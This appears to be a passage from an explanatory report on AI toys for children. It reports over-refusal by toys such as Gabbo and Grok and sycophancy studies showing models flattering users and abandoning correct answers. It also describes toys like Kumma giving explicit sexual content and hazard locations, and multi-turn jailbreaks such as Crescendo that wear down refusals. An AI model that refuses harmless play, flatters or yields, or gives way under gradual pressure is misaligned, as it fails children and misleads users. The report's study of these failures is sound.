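Noel Sharkey, whose daughter worried so much about her Tamagotchi, wrote *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021) with Amanda Sharkey. They argue that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it, because what matters is that someone ends up with a false belief. A toy can therefore deceive a child even if its maker only wanted it to be charming. In their view the deception is wrong if it does harm, for instance if an illusion of sentience leads people to rely on a machine for companionship or care. By this standard, a plush toy's "ouch" is harmless if a 4-year-old laughs at it but harmful if she lies awake over having hurt her bear.

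Turkle's objection holds even if the toy does no harm. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argues that a machine can perform an emotion but not have one, and that a relationship with such a machine lacks something essential even when it comforts. She describes children who settled for calling their electronic pets "alive enough". On this view, making a toy's displays of emotion more convincing makes the problem worse.

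A group of British experts brought together by two research councils in 2010 took a more permissive position. In the fourth of their five principles of robotics, they said that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. They accepted that robot toys can give pleasure and a kind of companionship, but they wanted people to be able to find out what a robot is. They also worried that manufacturers might get money from families by claiming that a robot had needs. Under this principle, a toy may act sad if nobody exploits the act and the child can find out that it is an act.

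The usual reply to all three is that toys and stories are full of pretend feelings. Puppets cry and storybook bears get lonely, and nobody considers this lying. Herbert Clark made a version of this argument about robots in a 2008 lecture, which Kahn and colleagues discuss. He compared robots to characters in a play. An audience can care about King Lear without confusing him with the actor. If children treat robots the same way, a robot that says it is afraid of the dark doesn't deceive them.

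Kahn and colleagues doubted that the children in their study were pretending, for three reasons. The children kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. Their behavior matched what they said. And Rachel Severson had asked other children directly whether they were only pretending that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. She found that children were pretending about a stuffed dog, but that those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending about the robot.

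The second reason is weak, because nearly all the children who later condemned the closet had watched in silence. Severson's finding is more damaging to the comparison with puppets, because it shows a difference between the robot and the stuffed animal on the point at issue. Her study also suggests adults are poor judges of what a child will take as make-believe. According to Shen, 42% of the 7-year-olds and 52% of the 10-year-olds thought people had a moral obligation not to hit Pleo, compared with 12% of the adults. A designer who finds a toy's whimper obviously make-believe is probably hearing it as an adult would.

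Pretence is honest when everyone involved knows about it and can stop. An AI toy that says "I'm sad" in the middle of a chat about dinosaurs, in the same voice it just used to state facts, gives no sign that it has started a game. In Xiao and colleagues' workshop, some children wanted their toys to tell the truth and made this one of the rules.

### Matching a toy's feelings to what it is

Kahn and colleagues saw two ways to design a robot and disliked both. A robot that lets people treat it as an object might encourage children to mistreat people, while one that protests, as Robovie did, claims human qualities it does not have.

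In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose a standard for judging such claims. They argue that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its actual capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not. Users overshoot when they respond to a system as though it had more welfare or status than it has, and undershoot when they respond as though it had less. They can also react to the wrong feeling, for instance if a system sounds happy when it is suffering.

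By this standard, a toy that cannot experience pain should not make a child feel that they have hurt it. A printed notice would not be enough to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face and voice and a label reading "I am not sentient". Its user might believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient. The problem is worse with an AI toy, because the label is on the box, which the parent will probably have thrown away.

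They consider attachment to stuffed animals and fictional characters natural and healthy, but worry about attachment that leads people to make real sacrifices for something with no needs. They exempt fiction and role-play from the policy as long as people return to their ordinary attitudes afterwards. In their example, a child in a play fight yells "ouch" while laughing, and the laugh shows that the pain is pretend. A toy that acts hurt in a game would need a similar signal.

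Schwitzgebel and Sebo think designers may play down a system's human features if they know that users tend to read too much into it. The studies of Robovie, Pleo and Alexa suggest that young children do this, so a toy for them should probably sound less emotional than one for adults. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also suggest that a state might let adults buy emotionally misleading AI with clear labels but forbid its sale to children, on the same grounds as tobacco and alcohol.

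The policy rests on a philosophical argument, and no experiment shows that children benefit from it. It also relies on knowing what a system can feel, which experts dispute. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recommend that language models express uncertainty about their moral status and explain why, but a 5-year-old would probably get little out of that. The closest a plush rabbit can come is probably to say, "I'm a toy, and toys don't get hurt the way you do."

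### Four wordings of one objection

Suppose a child calls a toy stupid for losing a guessing game, and the maker wants the toy to object. The toy could object in at least four ways.

| Wording | Example | Who or what is hurt | Evidence from children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of feeling | "That hurts my feelings." | The toy | Freier's on-screen character and Robovie made claims like this |
| Line in character | "The dragon clutches his heart and falls off his treasure!" | A character in a game | None on its use as an objection |
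| Rule | "No name-calling in this game." | Nobody | 44% chose a similar reply for Alexa in a questionnaire |
| Statement about people | "That would hurt a friend who had just lost." | An imagined friend | One child suggested something similar |

The claim to have feelings has the most evidence behind it and is the hardest to defend. Freier's comparison suggests that it makes children take an insult more seriously, but it does so by telling them something that nobody has reason to believe. Older children can also dismiss it easily. A boy of 11 or 12 told Andries and Robertson that Alexa might reply in a way that made you feel "sad or guilty", but that this was only programming and did not matter.

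A toy can act out feelings in character without claiming to have them, provided that the child is already playing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's exception would cover a dragon that faints, gets up and asks for a rematch. However, many makers give their toys a permanent character, so the child may never hear the toy speak out of character. The toy should be able to step out of the part, and a child who asks "Are you really hurt?" should get a plain no. Dangol and colleagues report that Grem, one of the Curio toys, separated fact from fantasy in a similar way when a child asked whether it liked swimming in the dump. Grem said that it could not swim, but that if it could, it would love to swim at a beautiful beach.

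Children seem comfortable with the idea of a rule. When Andries and Robertson asked how Alexa should respond to rudeness, the most popular answer, at 39%, was "Tell them to stop being rude", just ahead of ignoring the person. Only 13% wanted it to make a joke. These were opinions on a questionnaire, and a child who approves of the reply in class may not obey it at home. But the same preference appears in the Robovie interviews, where many children accepted a complaint about taking turns.

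The statement about people also came from a child. An 8-year-old girl in the Scottish interviews said that Alexa should not get mad, but should tell people not to use such language "because you might hurt someone's feelings". She also said that people "should always think that everything has feelings", so her "someone" may have included Alexa. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by writing "a friend" or "another kid" instead. The sentence is then true whether or not the toy has feelings, but a child who is annoyed with a machine has to imagine a person who isn't there.

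None of these studies compared the four wordings or systematically tested any of them in a toy that runs on a language model. Until one does, honesty is the better guide. By that standard, the rule and the statement about people are preferable in ordinary conversation, the line in character is acceptable during a game, and the claim of feeling is unacceptable.

### Answering "I love you"

Affection raises the same problem as insults. When a 5-year-old in the Cambridge play study told Gabbo "I love you", the toy answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the study, told the design magazine Dezeen in *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* that she does not think a toy should say it loves the child back. She suggested that it might instead call the remark sweet, explain that it is "just a toy and a bot" without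 feelings like the child's, and add that "you can give me a hug".

Gibson's reply is kind and tells a child who wonders about the toy what it is, but it sends mixed signals. "That's so sweet!" is what a person who felt touched would say, and the offer of a hug invites the closeness that the middle of the sentence plays down. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's machine with the label has the same problem, though a spoken explanation at the right moment is surely better than a label. An adult may take the phrase about not having feelings "like you do" as sensible caution about a disputed question, but a 4-year-old may conclude that the toy has some other kind of feelings.

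A maker could adapt the reply for insults, but if the toy only says it isn't hurt, that might encourage more of them. The boy who dismissed Alexa's reactions as programming also thought it was fine to be rude to Alexa, because "she's just a robot". So it makes sense to add a statement about people, such as "I'm a toy, so that doesn't hurt me, but it would hurt a friend." A 4-year-old may take in only half of that sentence. Gibson told Dezeen that her own wording would need testing with families "to see how it lands".

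## Declining a request

Gabbo refused a five-year-old's "I love you" by replying with a reminder about guidelines. The reply ended with "Let me know how you would like to proceed", which would suit an adult who had broken a website's terms of use. A reply like this could come from the language model's training, the toy's system prompt or a separate filter, and the maker has to find out which one caused it to fix it.

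### Where a refusal comes from

Language models learn to refuse during training. People, or other models, compare possible replies to risky requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred replies more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse can fail when a request is worded unusually. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, told Daily Voice that the models in these toys are "designed for adult users". Such a model may refuse to help an adult build a weapon but still tell a four-year-old things that would be fine for a sixteen-year-old.

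A toy maker can add limits for children to the system prompt, but the model receives them as text, along with everything the child has said, and follows them only as reliably as its training allows.

The safety filter, usually a separate and simpler program, scores each message for categories such as violence or sexual content and acts if a score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more unsuitable messages but also blocks more harmless ones. If a child mentions "killing" as part of a game, a filter that processes only one message at a time lacks the earlier messages that would show the context.

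The system prompt and the content filter can work against each other. For example, a child might ask a plush pirate to sink an enemy ship. The model follows its system prompt to play pirates and writes a line about cannonballs, but the filter classes the line as violence and replaces it with a notice. The child then hears the pirate drop out of character and speak formally in the middle of the game.

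FoloToy's bear Kumma showed a different kind of conflict in PIRG's 2025 tests, sometimes telling Murray and colleagues where a household keeps a dangerous object and, in the same reply, advising them to ask an adult. Combining helpfulness with caution could easily produce such a reply, but a child who wanted the object would still learn where to find it. Owners could also switch the bear from its default OpenAI model to others, and with one from the French company Mistral it gave an especially detailed answer about something no young child should try.

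### Why refusals weaken as a conversation goes on

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One cause is that the system prompt loses influence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2024) found that two older models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, which a talkative child can get through in a few minutes. The paper attributes this drift partly to a model spreading its attention over all the text so far, so that the opening instructions count for less as the text grows.

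A model's earlier replies also influence its later ones. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan (2024) showed with their "Crescendo" attack that a person can start with harmless questions and build on each answer until the model produces something it would have refused if asked directly. A curious child who asks "why?" after every answer may do something similar by accident.

Repeating a question can also get past a refusal, because replies are partly random. If a toy refused a certain question 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, a child who asked ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Attempts within a conversation are not independent, because the model's input includes its earlier refusals, but they are closer to independent if the toy clears the conversation each time the child switches it off.

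A toy that forgets can also protect a child. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so Murray and colleagues could not lead it gradually towards an unsuitable topic, but it also could not remember a favourite colour that a researcher had just told it. A maker can get some of this protection in a less dull toy by repeating the rules to the model before every reply and having the filter check the whole conversation.

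### What PIRG's testers got the toys to say

Early in a conversation, all three toys that PIRG could fully test in 2025 tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence. Curio's Grok usually said it wasn't sure and changed the subject, Miko 3 referred the testers to a grown-up, and Kumma often gave a little information before moving on. The toys failed more often when asked about hazardous household objects. Grok said where to find one and Miko 3 said where to find two, although the testers had set the user's age to 5 on both toys. Kumma said where to find several.

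The testers then held conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Grok kept to its limits. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual topics in explicit detail and introduced some that the testers had not mentioned. Introducing such topics is a worse failure than answering an inappropriate question, because a child would not need to know what to ask.

*Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. FoloToy also temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. When PIRG retested FoloToy's bear, Kumma, for its 2026 report, the bear cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. Any of several changes could explain the improvement, but it shows that a maker can improve how a toy refuses requests in a year.

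Alilo, which markets a plastic rabbit for children as young as 3, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a detailed review, but in 2026 the rabbit again gave sexually explicit answers. Of the seven toys PIRG tested, only the rabbit and a stuffed panda from GoLabs failed badly on content, and both also told testers where to find dangerous objects. NBC News found another failure in a plush cat from Contixo. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that testers easily coaxed the cat into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail. A toy cannot avoid this by refusing to discuss history, so its maker has to limit how much detail it gives as well as which topics it covers.

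The testers were adults looking for failures, and PIRG accepts that a child would be unlikely to ask some of their questions in the same way. But a child may talk to a toy every day for months, far longer than any tester did.

### Measuring refusals

*MinorBench* (2025) tests whether language models refuse 299 questions that they should not answer for a child, in categories such as danger and sexual content. It put every question to six models under four different system prompts, and used another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to judge whether each of the 7,176 replies was a refusal. Refusal rates varied substantially between models and system prompts, so a toy's maker cannot assume that a model is suitable for children just because its developer has trained it to be safe.

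*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), by Junfeng Jiao, Saleh Afroogh and colleagues, divided 200 risky prompts between children aged 7 to 12 and adolescents aged 13 to 17, and rated models' refusals from 0 to 5. It found serious weaknesses in leading models of the time. However, it did not cover children under 7, and many AI toys are for 3-year-olds.

*LLM Safety for Children* (2025) tested whole conversations and measured each model's defect rate, the percentage of conversations with at least one harmful reply. Models from Meta's Llama family did comparatively well and refused more often, but still had a defect rate of 29.6%. The share of individual replies that are harmful can be much lower than the defect rate. If each conversation had five replies, a 7% chance of harm in each would give a defect rate of about 30%. GPT-4o, the largest of the six models, had the highest defect rate. It was also Kumma's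 default model when the bear failed PIRG's tests.

Developers have since released much more capable models, but these have not solved the problem. *CAREBench* (2026) tests frontier models on requests from children and from people who want help to harm a child, including requests that don't openly mention anything prohibited. It found consequential gaps in every model. None of these benchmarks tests a finished toy in use by a child. A toy can do better than its model if the maker adds good instructions and filters, or worse if speech recognition garbles the question.

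Another limitation of MinorBench's refusal rate is that a toy that refused everything would score 100%. Testers also need harmless questions to measure over-refusal, which means declining something harmless because it resembles something forbidden. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) includes 250 such questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program, alongside 200 unsafe ones. An early version of Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless questions. The test was for adult users, and nobody seems to have an equivalent for children's games, which often involve pretend violence and death.

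Most of what children say to a toy is harmless, so even a low rate of over-refusal can produce many mistaken refusals. If a child makes 200 requests a week, 2 of them unsafe, and the toy handles 95% of each kind correctly, it will on average wrongly answer one unsafe request every ten weeks (2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a week) and wrongly refuse about ten harmless ones every week (198 × 0.05 = 9.9). An unsafe answer can do far more damage than a mistaken refusal, so a maker may reasonably accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one unsafe answer. But about five in six of the refusals this child hears will be mistakes, and the child may stop taking refusals seriously.

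Retailers and regulators will have to consider this balance when they decide which toys to allow. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, and Fairplay has asked the company to make the process transparent. If the approval test counted only failures to refuse, makers could pass it with toys that refuse almost every request.

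### Refusals that misfire

The Cambridge study of Gabbo includes an example of over-refusal. Emily Goodacre and Gibson filmed children aged 3 to 5 at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. They found that the toy's reply to "I love you" used language a child could not understand and did not explain why the subject was off limits. A five-year-old who understood part of the reply might conclude that saying "I love you" was against the rules. Gibson told Dezeen that the reply was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation" by the toy's guardrails.

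When a three-year-old offered the toy Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied, "I can't open the present", then changed the subject. Accepting a pretend present poses no safety risk. The child had asked the toy to pretend, but it described its actual abilities, as it did when another child told it to go to sleep. It could have accepted the present and asked what was inside.

Another three-year-old told the toy, "I'm sad." Gabbo misheard this, replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. This was closer to a speech-recognition error than a refusal, but the toy still didn't comfort the child. Goodacre worries in *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and then get no support from either. The study was small, used a single product and did not estimate how common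 such episodes are, but it is enough to show designers what to look for.

*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, November 2026) describes an even stranger refusal, by a plush toy whose seller markets it for children as young as three. A reporter had been asking the toy how babies are made. When she asked it to define a word, it apparently misheard her and answered, "I can't help with killing you." It then told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. It apologized after she pointed out that she hadn't mentioned self-harm. The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain the reply.

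The mistake in this reply was to act on one uncertain piece of speech and to name the frightening subject aloud, though parts of it would be sensible if a person really were in danger. Toys will keep mishearing children, so designers should write refusals that do little harm when they are wrong. "I'm not sure I heard you. Can you say that again?" is a safe first response to an unclear sentence. If the second attempt still suggests that the child may be in danger, the toy should stop the game and tell the child to go to a grown-up straight away, rather than keep questioning a frightened child to improve its transcript.

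Over-refusal also spoils ordinary play. Murray and colleagues found that the toy Grok readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. But when a tester asked whether they would have weapons as a Norse warrior, it told them to stick to "make-believe", which the tester was already doing. The toy had apparently reacted to the mention of weapons without recognising that they were imaginary.

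### What research on robots adds

In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz listed five conditions that a robot should check before accepting a request or command. If a condition isn't met, the robot can give that as its reason for refusing. The replies below apply these conditions to a toy.

| Condition | What the robot has to establish | A toy's reply if the condition fails |
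|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | "I don't know the rules of that game. Can you teach me?" |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to | "I can't tie your shoe, because my paws don't move." |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do the task now | "Let's finish this riddle first." |
| Role and obligation | Whether its role obliges it to do this for this person | "Your dad decides when bedtime is." |
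| Permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule or cause harm | "I won't help with that, because you could get burned." |

Existing toys mix these reasons up. Grok says it isn't sure about a forbidden topic when the real reason is the toy's rules, and the underlying model could very probably answer. The excuse is gentle but untrue, and it invites a child to ask again in simpler words. "I won't talk about that one" is more honest. Gabbo made a different mistake in its reply about the present, applying the capacity condition to a game in which it only had to pretend.

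Briggs and Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to refuse some commands and explain why. When a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a table, it refused and said there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked. Giving a specific reason is usually helpful because it lets the person solve the problem. But a child could also use the reason to get round a toy's refusal. If the toy says "You're too young", a six-year-old can say she is twenty, and if it says "You need permission", she can say that her mother agreed. For anything dangerous, the toy should give a reason, such as "Fire burns people", that still holds whatever the child claims.

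*Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), by Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams, argues that a robot's refusal should be more forceful when the requested wrong is more serious. The paper uses the linguistic idea of "face", a person's wish to be respected and free to act. Any refusal threatens face a little, and a blunt rebuke threatens it more. In the experiment, when a refusal's force didn't match the seriousness of the request, people judged it too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked the robot less. Miiloo's reprimand to a child who asked about Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh was far too forceful by this standard. Changing the subject with a joke would be too weak a response to a child who is about to climb onto a roof.

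Another risk is that asking a clarifying question about an immoral command can suggest that the robot would obey once it had the details. Dialogue systems often ask such questions when a command is unclear. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams found that people who saw a robot do this with an immoral command became more likely to think that the act was permissible in that situation. A toy should therefore check whether a request is acceptable before it asks for details. For example, if a child asks for help to hurt a brother, the toy should decline without asking which brother.

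In *Why and How Robots Should Say "No"* (2022), Briggs, Williams, Jackson and Scheutz bring this work together and treat when to reject a command and how to word the rejection as separate problems. Many questions about both remain open. Most participants in this research were adults, who are used to polite refusals. A four-year-old may not realize that "Hmm, maybe we could try something else" means no. Common Sense Media found that AI toys' responses were often too complex for young children, so a toy's refusal probably needs to be shorter and plainer than an adult would like.

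A little evidence about reasons comes from children. In *Evaluating Teachers as Social Agents* (1984), Larry Nucci asked pupils to rate how teachers responded to misbehaviour. Pupils thought better of teachers whose reasons suited the offence, such as pointing to the injury when one child had hit another, or to the rule when a child had broken a convention. Toys have less authority than teachers, but the finding is a reason against using one stock refusal for everything.

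### Three requests and how to answer them

Suppose a six-year-old tells a plush bear that she wants to make a campfire in her bedroom and asks it to help her find matches. The bear should refuse immediately and not hint at where they might be. It could say, "No, I won't help with matches. Real fire can burn you and your house. Let's make a pretend campfire out of cushions." It should then add, "Tell a grown-up if you want to see a real one." The refusal comes first in case she stops listening, she can't argue away the reason, and the cushions let her do most of what she wanted. If she says she already has the matches, the bear should stop suggesting the pretend campfire and tell her to put the matches down and fetch a grown-up now.

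The same child might later announce that she is going to blow up the dragon's castle. The bear doesn't need to refuse this, though a filter could easily treat it as the more dangerous request because it sounds like a bombing. The bear can say, "Boom! The tower falls down and the dragon flies off with smoke coming out of its ears. Who gets the treasure?" If she asks how to make a real bomb, the bear might answer, "I won't help with real ones, because they hurt people. Ours is made of thunder and jam. Shall we light it?" This gives her a real-world reason for the refusal and returns her to the story. One such question from a six-year-old hardly calls for involving an adult, though repeated ones would.

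A harmless question can still be one for a parent to answer. Suppose she asks whether her mum and dad are going to get divorced. Here the bear really doesn't know, so it can truthfully give that as its reason for not answering. It could say, "I'm a toy, so I can't know what they've decided. You could ask your mum or dad, or another grown-up you trust. Do you want to practise how to ask?" This reply avoids both guessing and cheerful reassurance, and practising gives her a way to act on her worry.

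Miko 3 came close to declining when a tester asked whether God was real, replying that "a human can give you a better answer than I can". But when asked whether the events in the Bible had happened, it called them "a mix of history and imagination". Some parents would agree with that and others would be angry to hear it from a robot. A maker who wants to leave religion to families has to test several wordings of the same question.

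In the BBC test, Curio's toy Grem steered sensitive questions towards adults, including one about how to run away from home. This is generally sensible, but a child who wants to run away may be afraid of the adults at home, so "a grown-up you trust, like a teacher" is a better suggestion than "your mum or dad". A toy that only talks cannot detect whether the child went to anyone, and an alert on a parent's phone could reach the person the child fears.

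Children will probably argue with these replies, as they did in Xiao and colleagues' workshop. The toy should then repeat the refusal in fewer words and offer the alternative once more. Inventing a new reason each time gives the child more to argue with, and giving in after several attempts teaches the child to keep asking.

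## Disagreeing with a child

Most of what a child gets wrong while talking to a toy is harmless. A six-year-old may insist that spiders have six legs, change her secret animal halfway through a guessing game, or ask the toy to confirm that her drawing is the best in the world. She may also announce that nobody is allowed to sit with Maya at lunch tomorrow, which puts no one in physical danger but will hurt Maya. Rules about dangerous topics don't cover any of these, so whether the toy objects depends on its language model's default behavior and the maker's system prompt.

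Some parents would like AI to disagree with children. Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed 10 American parents for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*. One worried that children would never have a conflict with a robot because it would "just do anything you say". Another suggested that a chatbot could have "healthy disagreements" with children who find it hard to socialize. The parents were talking about an imagined product, and half of them were against their children using AI at all.

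### Why language models tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. A model may accept a false statement about spiders, or it may approve of something the user has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this approval of the user "social sycophancy" in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters them by contradicting what they said.

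The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval, using the same kind of comparisons that teach them to refuse. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Since people often like a well-written reply that agrees with them, agreement scores higher. If people chose the flattering reply in 55 of every 100 comparisons, training that only maximized the score would push the model to flatter almost every time, rather than 55% of the time. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change the model.

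However, human approval may be only a small part of the cause of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Models first learn to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then from people's preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models' scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, and companies may train theirs differently. But if the result holds more widely, much of the flattery comes from text and examples that developers chose, and a toy maker who buys a finished model gets that flattery too.

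Models also give up correct answers under pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which the question "are you sure?" changed models' answers 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Yang and colleagues used stronger objections, some with invented justifications and citations, and their three finished models gave up correct answers 43% to 68% of the time. A six-year-old may well repeat a wrong answer several times, though she will not cite a source for it.

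### What agreement does to adults

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of what users said they had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) reports that the behaviour the models approved of included punching a sibling. One of the models was GPT-4o, which the bear Kumma used when PIRG tested the toy in 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

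The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies, compared with disapproving ones | Two imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
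|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies better and trusted their source more. In the real-conflict experiment, those who received sycophantic replies were also 13% more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives a company little reason to make it less sycophantic.

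Neither a warm, human style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a toy sound more robotic, or having it remind the child that it is a machine, would therefore probably not undo the effect of bad advice. A toy can also keep its friendly voice when it disagrees.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies, which were more likely than the sycophantic ones to include the other person's point of view. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider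 that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. The two teams measured different things, but a toy that stops flattering a child may not do much good unless it also brings up Maya's point of view.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. If children choose in the same way, letting them pick their toy's personality will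 not solve the problem.

### What is known about children and teenagers

All of these participants were adults, and their average age in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was 38. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with children or teenagers. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers on both projects, told the Associated Press (2026) that the effects could be "even more critical for kids and teenagers", who are still learning to tolerate conflict and to recognize when they are wrong. This worry is reasonable, but a child who regularly argues with parents and classmates may already get plenty of practice.

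Research from 2025 and 2026 on young people mostly describes how they use chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in Queens, told Education Week (2026) that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to solve problems with each other. She may be right, but children who struggle with their classmates may also be the ones who turn to chatbots. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, raises the same concern as Suskind about losing the friction and making-up of human relationships. It adds that autistic teenagers might come to expect people to be as endlessly patient as an AI companion.

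### How far children follow a machine

A toy that disagrees can only help if children take some notice of it, and several experiments suggest that they sometimes take too much notice. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested 40 children aged 4 to 10 with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll whose speech a researcher controlled from a phone. Each child watched five short videos and said whether the behaviour described was OK. Two videos were about moral offences (teasing and hitting), and three were about breaking conventions, such as standing up during story time. Some children then played tic-tac-toe with the doll and others with an adult. When these children answered the questions again, their partner answered first and said everything was OK. A third group answered again without a partner.

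Children who had heard the doll were more likely than those without a partner to change their answers about teasing and hitting from "not OK" to "OK". The doll made no significant difference to their answers about conventions. The adult had a significant effect on answers about conventions but not on answers to moral questions. The doll's result is odd because children usually hold more firmly to moral rules than to conventions. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing the doll to see what would happen. Only 12 children heard the doll, and there were only two moral questions, so the pattern could easily be a fluke.

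The doll did not have the same success when it urged children to break a rule. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked them not to open it and left the room for up to five minutes. Some children were alone, while others were with the doll or the adult, who encouraged them once a minute to look inside. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as children on their own, while those with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds. One boy moved the box away from the doll and called it "very naughty".

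*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used the psychologist Solomon Asch's test of peer pressure, in which a participant hears everybody else answer before saying which of three lines is the same length as another line. Here, 22 children aged 7 to 9 sat with three small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 questions, and another 21 children did the test alone. The children with robots made more mistakes on those 12 questions, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had guessed at random between the two wrong options. The groups did not differ significantly on the six questions that the robots answered correctly. Adults followed a group of people in the same test but did not follow the robots.

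The experiment did not test children with human peers, so it cannot show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The robots also had advantages that a toy usually lacks, since there were three of them, they all agreed, and the experimenter treated them as fellow participants. Asch found that a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity among adults, so a sibling who contradicts a mistaken toy may protect a child from its influence. Tony Belpaeme, who worked on the robot study, also worried about commercial influence, asking in the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* what would happen if robots suggested which products to buy.

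A robot can sway children without speaking. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 children aged 6 to 11 each made a necklace with QTRobot, a humanoid about 63 centimetres tall with a face on a screen. In each of 12 trials, the child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which was controlled by a hidden person. The robot looked happy in half of the trials and sad in the other half, and the child then decided whether to keep the bead or swap it. Children swapped the bead in 124 of the 132 trials in which the robot looked sad and kept it in 117 of the 132 in which it looked happy. Whether the robot expressed the emotion with its face, its body or both made no significant difference.

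We can't tell from this pilot study why the children gave way. They may have felt sorry for the robot, wanted to please it, or taken a frown to mean "try another one", since they were supposed to be making the necklace together. The researchers did not interview the children afterwards or include a neutral comparison, such as the robot saying "I'm sad" in a flat voice without acting it out. But the beads were a matter of taste, and the children nearly always gave up their own choice without hearing a reason, so a sad face is a poor way for a toy to disagree. It may work through guilt, it works just as well when the toy is wrong, and a company could also use it when the child tries to say goodbye.

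### Disagreeing without taking over

A toy that agrees with everything teaches a child little and may do some harm. If a child had just teased somebody, a sycophantic toy would approve of teasing, as Cayla did. However, a child may give in to a toy that disagrees even when the toy is wrong, because it misheard the child or the model made a mistake. Reducing one of these risks tends to increase the other, and no single wording removes both.

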